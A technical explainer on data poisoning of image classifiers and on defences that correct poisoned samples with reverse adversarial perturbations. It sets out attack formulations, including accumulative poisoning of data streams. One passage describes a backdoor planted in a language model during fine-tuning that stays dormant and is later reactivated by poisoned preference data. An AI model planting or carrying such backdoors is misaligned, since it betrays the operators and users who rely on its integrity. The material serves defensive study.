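# Correcting poisoned training samples with reverse adversarial perturbations and min-max training

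## Background: poisoned data, small perturbations and two-level optimisation

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. Most models learn from material that strangers produce, such as web pages, emails and user feedback, so anyone who can add altered examples to it gains some control over the finished model without touching its code. Spam filters were an early target. An attacker can teach a filter to block ordinary email by filling spam messages with words common in ordinary email, a weakness that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces to work from 2008. The best-known case is probably Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as evidence that poisoning already happens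 outside the laboratory.

Many defences either discard suspicious examples or make training less sensitive to them. Another approach is to repair these examples before the model learns from them, by changing each one slightly in a direction that should undo the damage. The method runs the attacker's optimisation procedure in the opposite direction, so this section describes that procedure first.

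### The classifier and its training step

Take an image classifier $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ is a list of pixel values, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable weights), and the output is a probability for each possible class. A loss $\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)$ measures how badly that output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. For a batch $S$ of labelled images, $\mathcal{L}(S;\theta)$ is the loss over the whole batch. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, write one training step as

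$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S_t;\theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the batch at round $t$ and $\beta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. Someone who controls only the data can influence the parameters only through that gradient.

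### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

One can also hold the parameters fixed and ask how the loss responds to the input. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered very slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong:

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. A common value is 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, which most researchers treat as invisible to humans. Some poisoning experiments allow the attacker larger changes. Pang and colleagues go up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels.

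The standard way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their experiments:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{k},y;\theta)\right)\right).$$

At each step the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with $\epsilon$ set to 8 levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each. A pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches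 108 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with $\epsilon$ set to 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than $\epsilon$, so a pixel can reach the edge of its range and still have steps left to move back.

The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It cut an unprotected MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Several smaller steps usually reduce accuracy further, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

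Nobody can prove that PGD finds the worst perturbation for a neural network, because the loss has many separate local maxima within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the maxima were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss than PGD does, but acknowledge that an isolated higher maximum could exist.

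Despite its name, PGD in this form increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the same procedure lower the loss, as sample correction requires.

### Kinds of poisoning

A poison sample changes $\theta$ because the model trains on it, whereas an ordinary adversarial example fools a finished model without changing $\theta$. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates what the attacker wants from what the attacker alters. This distinction is useful for reading the table below, where label flipping is a method and the other entries are goals.

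| Attack | Purpose | Training inputs | Training labels | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (delusive) attack | Lower accuracy on clean inputs in general | Altered, unless the attacker only flips labels | Altered in some versions | Untouched |
| Targeted attack | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | Usually altered | Altered in some versions | Untouched |
| Backdoor | Wrong answers wherever a trigger pattern appears | Nearly always altered to carry the trigger | Usually switched to the attacker's class | The attacker adds the trigger |
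| Label flipping | A means, often to an availability attack | Untouched | Altered | Untouched |

Correction is relevant to availability attacks that change only the input features, within a budget, and leave the labels alone. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) define delusive attacks this way in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*. The restriction matters in practice because a defence that adjusts pixels does not correct a false label.

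The danger of such attacks to large networks is less settled than the literature suggests. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacks that succeed against deep networks without changing labels tend to perturb a large share of the training set, and they doubt that a real attacker could often control that much of it. The share may matter less when training data arrives in a stream, because the attacker can adjust the poison as the model changes.

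### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

Suppose the attacker works offline, with all the poison in place before training starts. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the clean training set, $\mathcal{P}$ the attacker's manipulation of it, and $S_{\text{val}}$ a separate clean set that stands in for future inputs. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\mathcal{P}} \ \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{P}(S_{\text{train}});\theta).$$

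The learner trains on the poisoned set as if it were clean and obtains parameters $\theta^{*}$. The attacker looks for the manipulation that maximises the loss of $\theta^{*}$ on clean data. This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's outer objective depends on the solution of the learner's inner optimisation.

Poisoning is hard to optimise because the poison affects the outer loss only through a complete training run. Changing one pixel in one image changes $\theta^{*}$, and to know by how much, the attacker would in principle have to train again. Early attacks therefore targeted simple models, such as support vector machines, whose inner problem has an exact solution. For neural networks, Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 method that approximates training by several gradient steps and then differentiates back through all of them. It needed so much memory that poison samples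 were crafted one at a time, and it was applied only to a single-layer network. A later method needs less computation because it skips the training run. The attacker chooses poison whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's own goal, so that ordinary training steps also move the model towards that goal.

### Bilevel, min-max and min-min

Two other nested problems are easy to confuse with this one because they are written in almost the same way. In bilevel poisoning, the two levels have different objectives and use different data. The learner lowers the loss on the poisoned set, while the attacker raises the loss on a clean set.

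Min-max training, also known as adversarial training, has a single objective and two opposed players. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right].$$

The inner player looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on each sample, and the learner fits the parameters $\theta$ to the perturbed samples. The learner now solves the outer problem instead of the inner one, which makes the optimisation much easier. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the worst perturbation a little, but to first order that shift does not affect the loss, because $\delta$ is already at a maximum. So the learner can find $\delta$ with PGD, treat it as fixed, and take a normal training step. Danskin's theorem makes this precise for smooth losses. Real networks break its assumptions, and PGD finds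 only approximate maxima, but the training loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. The bilevel attacker cannot treat the inner solution as fixed in this way, because the parameters that minimise the loss on poisoned data do not maximise the loss on clean data.

In a min-min problem both levels lower the same loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right].$$

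Perturbations that lower the loss can also poison training data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used them to let people publish photographs that nobody could usefully train on. They alternated a limited number of training steps with PGD steps of reversed sign, which lower the loss, until the model's error on the perturbed images fell below a set threshold. An image whose loss is already near zero contributes almost no gradient, so a network that later trains on such images learns little from their real content. With every training image perturbed by at most 8/255, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) scored 19.93% on clean CIFAR-10 test images, against 94.77% after training on the originals. Loss-raising noise of the same size, computed separately for each image, did not stop the network from learning.

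This result is a problem for repairing data by lowering its loss, because it shows that whether a perturbation raises or lowers the loss does not determine whether it helps or harms the model. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a third level of optimisation, giving a min-min-max problem, because min-max training can otherwise break the protection that loss-lowering noise provides.

### When the data arrive as a stream

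In offline training, the attacker has to choose the poisoned data in advance, and training then shuffles the batches. Recommendation systems and face recognition on phones often keep updating on data that users have just supplied. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began a systematic study of poisoning in this online setting, which earlier work had mostly not studied.

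Papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows about the stream. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares two attackers. The first knows the entire stream, may insert examples anywhere and cares only about the final model. The second, more realistic attacker knows only what has arrived so far, can act only at set moments and tries to keep the loss high throughout. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker perturbs the current item without knowing any future one, which turns poisoning into a control problem. Pang and colleagues let the attacker inspect the current parameters and tailor each batch to them, so one update step replaces the full training run in the bilevel formula. The attacker can also spread the poisoning over many batches so that a single later batch does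 great damage, which is called accumulative poisoning.

Poisoning is harder to defend against online than offline. Each batch has to go into the model soon after it arrives, which leaves little time for analysis, and some services save computation by monitoring only a summary figure such as accuracy. The defender receives the sample $\hat{x}$ without the clean original $x$ to compare it with, and does not know in advance which samples are poisoned or when the poisoning will start.

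### Filter, limit or correct

A defender can refuse the sample, limit what it does to the model, or change it.

Filtering means training only on samples that fall inside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. The set might be a ball of radius $R$ around the origin, or a region around each class average, which the defender computes from trusted data. Wang and colleagues prove that the plain ball is a weak defence for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The attacker can bring the model within a given distance of their target with a number of inserted examples that grows only logarithmically as that distance shrinks. A smaller $R$ slows the attack, but it also throws out clean samples and slows learning. Filters did well when the classes were far apart and worse on harder problems. Those results concern inserted examples. A poison sample that stays within a small budget of a real image is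 harder still to filter because it resembles clean data.

Limiting the update usually means gradient clipping. The defender picks a bound $c$ and shortens any gradient $g$ that exceeds it, keeping its direction:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right).$$

Clipping gradients works well against crude attacks. Pang and colleagues simulated federated learning, where separate devices send gradients to a shared model. They sent a single poisoned update, with its loss scaled up fifty-fold, to a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 83% accuracy. Without clipping, accuracy fell to 10.18%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With a bound of 10 it fell to 72.07%, and with a bound of 1 it stayed at 83.14%. But tight clipping also slows learning from clean data, and it doesn't change a harmful gradient that is already within the bound.

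Before the update, correction replaces a sample with a nearby version on which the loss is lower. It discards no data and needs no cap on the gradient, but it does need a way to tell which samples to leave alone. Zhu and colleagues found that correcting every sample, including clean ones, reduces the model's accuracy, an effect called over-correction.

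## How an attacker poisons a data stream

Poisoning a stream takes far less computation than solving the offline bilevel problem. When batch $S_T$ arrives, the learner already has parameters $\theta_T$ and is about to take one step. An attacker who can read those parameters can work out where the step will lead without simulating a training run. Let $g_{\mathcal{P}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned batch $\mathcal{P}(S_T)$, taken at $\theta_T$. The attacker's problem at round $T$, as Pang and colleagues pose it, is then

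$$\max_{\mathcal{P}}\ \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\,\theta_T-\beta\,g_{\mathcal{P}}).$$

### From one update to an inner product

The update takes the parameters from $\theta_T$ to $\theta_{T+1}=\theta_T-\beta\,g_{\mathcal{P}}$. Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient on the clean validation set, also taken at $\theta_T$. Over a short distance the validation loss changes almost linearly, so a first-order expansion gives

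$$\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_{T+1}) = \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)-\beta\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_{\mathcal{P}}+O(\beta^2).$$

The attacker cannot change the first term at round $T$, and $\beta$ is positive. To raise the validation loss as far as possible, the attacker therefore makes the inner product as small as possible, and preferably negative:

$$\min_{\mathcal{P}}\ g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_{\mathcal{P}}.$$

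When the inner product is positive, a step that lowers the loss on the batch also lowers it on the validation set, which is why ordinary training works. The same step raises the validation loss if the inner product is negative.

Suppose the model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is $(1,0)$. A clean batch with gradient $(0.8,0.2)$ gives an inner product of 0.8, so the step changes the validation loss by $-0.1\times0.8=-0.08$. If the attacker alters the images so that the batch gradient becomes $(-0.8,0.2)$, the same step changes the validation loss by $+0.08$. Both batch gradients are about 0.82 long, so a limit on gradient length would affect both equally.

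In practice the attacker can control the gradient only by choosing pixels within the perturbation budget. Pang and colleagues search for those pixels with PGD, using the inner product as the objective instead of the ordinary loss.

### Preparing the model for a later batch

An attacker can solve this one-step problem again in every round. Pang and colleagues call this strategy greedy and attribute it to earlier online attacks such as Wang and Chaudhuri's. Each poisoned batch does only a little harm, so accuracy falls gradually, and an operator who monitors it has time to stop training.

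The inner product also depends on the parameters at which the attacker evaluates the two gradients, and the greedy attacker takes those parameters as given. Accumulative poisoning changes them first. Let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for the subtle changes that the attacker makes to a series of earlier batches, and $\theta'$ for the parameters that the model has reached at round $T$ as a result. With both gradients now taken at $\theta'$, the attacker solves

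$$\min_{\mathcal{P},\mathcal{A}}\ g_{\text{val}}(\theta')^{\top}\,g_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta')$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta')\le\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)+\gamma.$$

To keep accuracy looking normal, the attacker constrains the validation loss to rise by at most a small tolerance $\gamma$ before the trigger batch arrives. The attacker's objective is to make the model so sensitive to the trigger batch that one training step on it does great damage.

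The attacker pursues both aims in every batch of the accumulative phase. They perturb the images so that the batch gradient stays close to the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps the model learning roughly as usual. They also shift the batch gradient towards the direction in which the inner product rises fastest. Because the learner steps against the gradient, each update then lowers the inner product. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second aim.

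In the two-parameter example, the same unmodified trigger images might give the gradient $(0.8,0.2)$ at the start and $(-0.8,0.2)$ after the accumulative phase. The trigger batch can therefore be entirely clean. A defender who inspects only the batch on which the model collapses may find nothing to correct, so a defence that corrects samples has to act during the accumulative phase. Unlike a backdoor, this attack does its damage during training, without the attacker needing access to test inputs.

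For this calculation, the attacker needs the current parameters, a validation set and the trigger batch itself. The trigger batch's gradient enters every accumulative step, so the attacker must know or supply that batch in advance. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) notes that an attacker on a stream has to predict both future data and future states of the model, including the effect of their own earlier changes. Pang and colleagues avoid part of this prediction by using the current parameters $\theta_t$ in place of the unknown final ones. Their method requires second derivatives, which they estimate take two to five times as much computation as a forward pass.

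### What happened when the attacker altered images

For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on clean data for a burn-in phase of 40 epochs, or full passes through the training set. After these 20,000 updates on batches of 100 images, the model reached 83.38% accuracy, and the attack began. In the online-learning experiments, they altered the images themselves, used 100 PGD steps per batch, and ended the accumulative phase early if accuracy left a set range, for example by falling below 80%. They measured the single-step drop, which is the accuracy lost in one update on the trigger batch, because a monitor cannot intervene partway through an update.

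The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from that one update. In the two right-hand columns, the attacker re-optimises any poisoned trigger throughout the accumulative phase.

| Trigger batch | No accumulative phase | After an accumulative phase | The same, with the learner's momentum raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.69 | −3.95 | −8.23 |
| Altered by up to 8/255 | −1.27 | −5.26 | −6.72 |
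| Altered by up to 16/255 | −2.53 | −8.92 | −11.09 |
| Altered by up to 0.1 | −2.86 | −11.04 | −11.99 |

The accumulative phase makes the trigger more harmful and turns a clean batch that would have helped the model into one that hurts it. Still, the largest drop is about 12 points, which is serious but far from destroying the classifier.

The results in the right-hand column also depend on changing the momentum setting of the learner's optimiser, which someone who only supplies data does not normally control. Momentum carries part of each earlier update into the next, and Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase. Without that increase, the drop at the usual budget of 8/255 is about 5 points.

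The accumulative phase had already lowered accuracy by two to five points for the models in the two right-hand columns, which scored between 78% and 82% just before the trigger. Whether an operator would notice this drop depends on how much the service's accuracy normally fluctuates.

An attacker who controls only part of each batch can still do harm. In a separate test with an optimised trigger, altering every image in each batch caused a drop of 12.03 points, while altering one image in ten caused a drop of 6.23. The poison is also a small share of all the data the model has seen, since two fully poisoned epochs after 40 clean ones make up 4.76% of the total.

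### What happened when the attacker altered gradients

The fall from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update that Pang and colleagues highlight comes from the federated simulation, where the attacker alters the clients' gradients directly and does not have to find images that produce a harmful gradient. The accumulative phase ran for 1,000 steps with $\lambda=0.02$, the server clipped gradients to a length of 10, and the trigger batch was clean.

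Pang and colleagues also let this attacker offset the honest clients' updates. The attacker works out the total update they want, subtracts what the honest clients will contribute, and sends the difference. In a real system, the attacker would have to see the honest updates before the server adds them up. The result shows that an accumulative attack can cripple a model when it faces few constraints, but it is poor evidence of what an attacker who can only upload photographs could do.

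In this setting, longer preparation made the trigger much more damaging. A clean trigger did no visible harm after 50 accumulative steps, when accuracy was 84.12%, but after 500 steps it reduced accuracy to 41.71%. A poisoned trigger reduced accuracy to 34.36% after only 200 steps.

Later work supports the view that altering data is a weaker attack than altering gradients. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compares the two under a common threat model by reconstructing data points whose gradients match a malicious gradient as closely as possible. Data poisoning was less effective overall because data points cannot produce every gradient an attacker might want, but it could still cover the same range of severity, up to an availability attack on a neural network. The gap between 12 points and 54 may therefore narrow with stronger data attacks, although an attacker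 who can make only small changes to real photographs is more restricted.

### Clipping and anomaly detection

An accumulative attack gets past gradient clipping more easily than a crude one-step attack because it spreads its influence over many moderate gradients instead of one very large one. The next table shows accuracy after the trigger update in the federated simulation. The one-step attacker scales up the loss twenty-fold, while the accumulative attacker uses a clean trigger after 1,000 steps with $\lambda=0.02$.

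| Limit on gradient length | One-step attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

A clipping limit of 1 stops the one-step attack completely, but the accumulative attack still lowers accuracy by about 14 points. The limit has to be ten times tighter before the model is nearly safe, and even then an attacker who raises $\lambda$ to 0.08 still reduces accuracy to 76.55%. Tight clipping also slows convergence, which in a continuously updated service affects every batch, including the great majority that are not poisoned.

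Pang and colleagues tested four anomaly detectors on the altered images. One measures how close a sample's internal features are to stored features from correctly classified training images, another estimates the local dimension of the data around the sample, and the other two fit Gaussian models to the features. All four scored accumulative samples as more normal than samples from a one-step attack. The comparison reports detector scores at different perturbation sizes but not how often a tuned detector would catch the attack, so the results show only that accumulative samples are harder to detect than one-step samples.

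These results are from 2021, on small images and a modest network. Zhu and colleagues later used the same attack to test their correction method.

### Poisoning one task in a sequence

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still listed accumulative poisoning as a direction for future research, along with attacks on continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks. They suggested that continual updating makes such models more resistant to traditional poisoning. An experiment from the same year suggests the opposite, at least for models that keep none of their old data.

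*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much less information and access than Pang and colleagues did. The attacker sees the data for one task, knows nothing about earlier or later tasks and has no access to the model. Because the attacker has no gradients to optimise against, it applies ordinary image corruptions such as blur. The simplest version corrupts every class in the task. A "bait" version corrupts only half the classes, so the model can use the corruption to distinguish them from the other half, which reduces the need to learn what the objects look like.

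In one experiment, CIFAR-10 was split into five tasks of two classes each, and the third task was poisoned. The learner used Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises a model for departing from its earlier outputs. By the end of the sequence, the bait attack had lowered average accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy fell by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 points on the later ones, although their data was clean. When the model instead trained on all ten classes at once with the same poison, accuracy fell only on the poisoned task. In a sequence, the model trains on the poisoned task without clean examples of the other classes, which would help preserve its accuracy on them.

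The effect varies with the learning method. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the bait attack lowered the accuracy of Learning without Forgetting by 8.9 points. It lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but that model reached only 33.9% without any attack. The attacker has to corrupt nearly all the images in the chosen classes, since corrupting 80% did much less harm than corrupting all of them. Methods that store samples from earlier tasks weaken the attack, because training is then more like training on all the tasks at once.

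Pawlak and colleagues point out that monitoring accuracy may not reveal this attack either. A defender who has no older data takes the validation images from the incoming task, so the validation set is poisoned too and accuracy on it looks reasonable. They propose saving the model before each task, measuring how much its internal activations change during training, and restoring the saved version if the change is suspicious. The detector caught 80% of the simple attacks and 60% of the bait attacks. Its overall accuracy, 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, overstates how well it works, because 92% of the test tasks were clean and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%.

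### Limits on what a defender can guarantee

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks on a sequence of tasks a defender can withstand in principle. They study learners that fit each new task while a penalty keeps the parameters near their previous values. They classify attacks by three properties. A frequent attack hits a fixed proportion of all tasks, however long the sequence grows. An unbounded attack has a budget per task that grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. A shifted attack moves the average of the data, while a non-shifted attack only adds noise around it.

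When attacks are frequent and either shifted or unbounded, there are problems on which no learner of this kind can guarantee convergence to the best model. A persistent shift in the data looks statistically the same as a real change of task, so any penalty strong enough to resist the attack also stops the model from learning what is new. Convergence is still possible if the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, or poisons many with bounded, non-shifted noise. The convergence guarantees are for linear regression with poisoned labels, so they do not carry over directly to small changes in pixels.

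Their experiments again show that accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning. They poisoned 10 of 100 tasks built from CIFAR-100, training only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained image network. Test accuracy stayed stable, while a score that compares two consecutive parameter updates jumped at each attack. A method that replays stored samples did better than EWC when attacks were rare but significantly worse when they were frequent.

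Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove upper limits on the damage from an attacker who watches every update and adapts, which is closer to the attacker Pang and colleagues assume. They derive these limits only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. The limits apply to the attacker's average success over the long run, so a brief collapse after one trigger batch could be severe and still barely affect that average.

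### Language models and other sequential training

Large language models also learn in stages, and a similar build-up can occur across those stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. When they poisoned 2% of the examples that teach refusal, a trigger phrase produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time. Later preference training on clean data, which teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, reduced that rate to almost zero and seemed to remove the backdoor.

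The backdoor planted in the earlier training stage was still in the model, but dormant. In one version of preference training, a separate reward model learns to score answers and then guides the language model. Poisoning 5% of the preference data in that version had little effect by itself, but it reactivated the backdoor when the earlier stage was also poisoned. As in accumulative poisoning, a check on either stage alone would have missed the danger. But these attacks replace answers or swap preferences to plant a backdoor, so a small correction to the input would not undo them.

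Backdoor research on continual learning has focused on making the backdoor survive later clean tasks. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that poison 5% of each infected task, including one that ties the trigger to the network's most stable neurons. *BadGCL* (2026) attacks models that learn from graphs. Its backdoor worked every time and never faded in a model that gives each task its own parameters, because later training did not overwrite them.

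Some models keep updating on unlabelled inputs after deployment, which is called test-time adaptation and lets an attacker poison them through the test stream. The attacker in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses that stream to cause chosen misbehaviour without touching the original training data. The danger depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues removed some of the stronger assumptions about the attacker, such as access to other users' benign samples, and found test-time adaptation methods more robust than earlier studies had suggested.

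## Reversing the attack objective to correct a sample

An attacker who poisons a single batch of a stream chooses pixels that make the inner product of the batch gradient and the clean validation gradient $g_{\text{val}}$ as small as possible. A defender who has the same model and some clean validation data can solve the opposite problem. Suppose an image $\hat{x}$ arrives with label $y$. The defender keeps the label and searches the perturbation budget around $\hat{x}$ for the version that makes the inner product as large as possible:

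$$\tilde{x}\in\arg\max_{\lVert x'-\hat{x}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta).$$

The model then trains on $\tilde{x}$ instead of $\hat{x}$. A batch gradient is the average of its samples' gradients, so the defender can correct each sample separately. To first order, a training step on $\tilde{x}$ lowers the validation loss at least as much as a step on any other image in the search region. If the attacker changed no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, that region includes the clean original, so $\tilde{x}$ is at least as useful as the original for that one step. It may still look different from the original, because the objective has no term for matching the original's pixels.

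### What the exact reversal needs

PGD can carry out this search if the defender replaces the ordinary loss with the inner product:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\!\left[g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x^{k},y;\theta)\right]\right)\right).$$

The bracket already contains a derivative with respect to the parameters, and PGD differentiates it again with respect to the pixels, so the defender needs mixed second derivatives. The software takes the dot product of the parameter gradient and the fixed vector $g_{\text{val}}$, then differentiates the result with respect to the image. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, which would have one entry for every pair of a pixel and a parameter. Pang and colleagues compute the same kind of quantity in their attack.

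Their algorithm also has two optional refinements that a defender could use. The first resamples the validation batch in each round so that the perturbations do not overfit it. The second normalises the gradients so that only the angle between them matters. Without normalisation, the search can increase a positive inner product just by making the sample's gradient longer.

The validation data is a harder requirement to meet. A service usually has some trusted data from its burn-in phase, but that data becomes outdated as the stream changes. If users start uploading a new kind of photograph, an old validation set will favour changes that make the new photographs resemble the old ones. The defender also can't use the same set to check the model, because every corrected sample has been fitted to it.

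There is a further problem with accumulative poisoning. The formula above reverses only the greedy, one-step attack. In the accumulative phase, the attacker instead alters batch $S_t$ to maximise

$$g_{\mathcal{A}}^{\top}\left(g_{\text{clean}}+\lambda h\right),\qquad h=\nabla_\theta\!\left(g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_{\text{trigger}}\right),$$

where $g_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the gradient on the altered batch and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient on the original one. The harm comes through $h$, which depends on the trigger batch. To reverse this objective exactly, the defender would need a batch that has not arrived yet and that only the attacker may know. Agreement with the validation gradient is a poor substitute, because the $g_{\text{clean}}$ term keeps the altered batch close to normal learning. The exact reversal is therefore exact for one greedy step and only a heuristic against a long preparation.

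### The surrogate: lowering the sample's own loss

In practice, defenders use a simpler objective that needs no validation data. Zhu and colleagues correct a sample by running ordinary PGD with the sign flipped:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{k},y;\theta)\right)\right),\qquad x^{0}=\hat{x}.$$

This method, reverse adversarial generation, uses only the received image, its label, the current model and a first derivative. If poisoning made the image fit its label less well, a small change that makes it fit better should undo some of the poisoning.

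That is a plausible heuristic, but it comes with a weaker justification than its origins suggest. Zhu and colleagues attribute reverse adversarial generation to Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, and call it principled. The defence in that earlier paper is min-max training, which raises the loss on each image before the model learns from it. The guarantee for min-max training does not carry over when the sign changes. If the clean image $x$ lies within the budget of $\hat{x}$, then for any fixed model

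$$\min_{\lVert x'-\hat{x}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\lVert x'-\hat{x}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta).$$

Making the right-hand side small also makes the clean loss small, but making the left-hand side small doesn't guarantee this, since the clean loss can be anywhere above it. Whether loss-lowering correction helps therefore depends on what the attacker did, as a very small model can show.

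### A two-pixel example

For example, suppose a logistic classifier with weights $w=(2,-1)$ classifies images of two pixels. For an image with label $+1$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. The clean image is $x=(0.3,0.4)$, which gives $w\cdot x=0.2$ and a loss of 0.598. The attacker and the defender may each change a pixel by up to 0.1.

For every image with label $+1$, the loss falls when the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a closed form for the best loss-lowering change under the logistic loss, so no search is necessary. The change to each pixel is the label times the budget times the sign of that pixel's weight. Here that means adding 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracting 0.1 from the second, regardless of any earlier changes to the image.

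| Image received | Its loss | After correction | Loss after correction | Distance from the clean image, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5), from a loss-raising attacker | 0.744 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.598 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4), clean | 0.598 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.474 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.3), from a loss-lowering attacker | 0.474 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.371 | 0.2 |

If the attacker raised the loss, correction restores the clean image exactly. If the image was never attacked, correction moves it by the full budget and produces the same image that a loss-lowering attack would have produced. If the attacker lowered the loss, correction moves the image further in the same direction, leaving it twice the budget away from the clean image.

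The loss improves in all three rows, so a defender who watches only the loss would conclude that correction had worked every time.

The simplicity of the example also helps explain the exact restoration in the first row. A linear model's gradient has the same signs for every image, and the attack and the correction both used the same full budget. If the attacker had moved each pixel by only 0.05, the correction would have overshot by 0.05. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so there is no reason to expect the correction to restore the original pixels, even when the budgets match.

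### Correction also shortens the gradient

Even when correction fails to restore an image, it can limit the harm the image does. For label $+1$, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is $-r\,x$, where $r=1/(1+e^{w\cdot x})$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. As the loss falls, $r$ also falls, and the sample moves the weights less.

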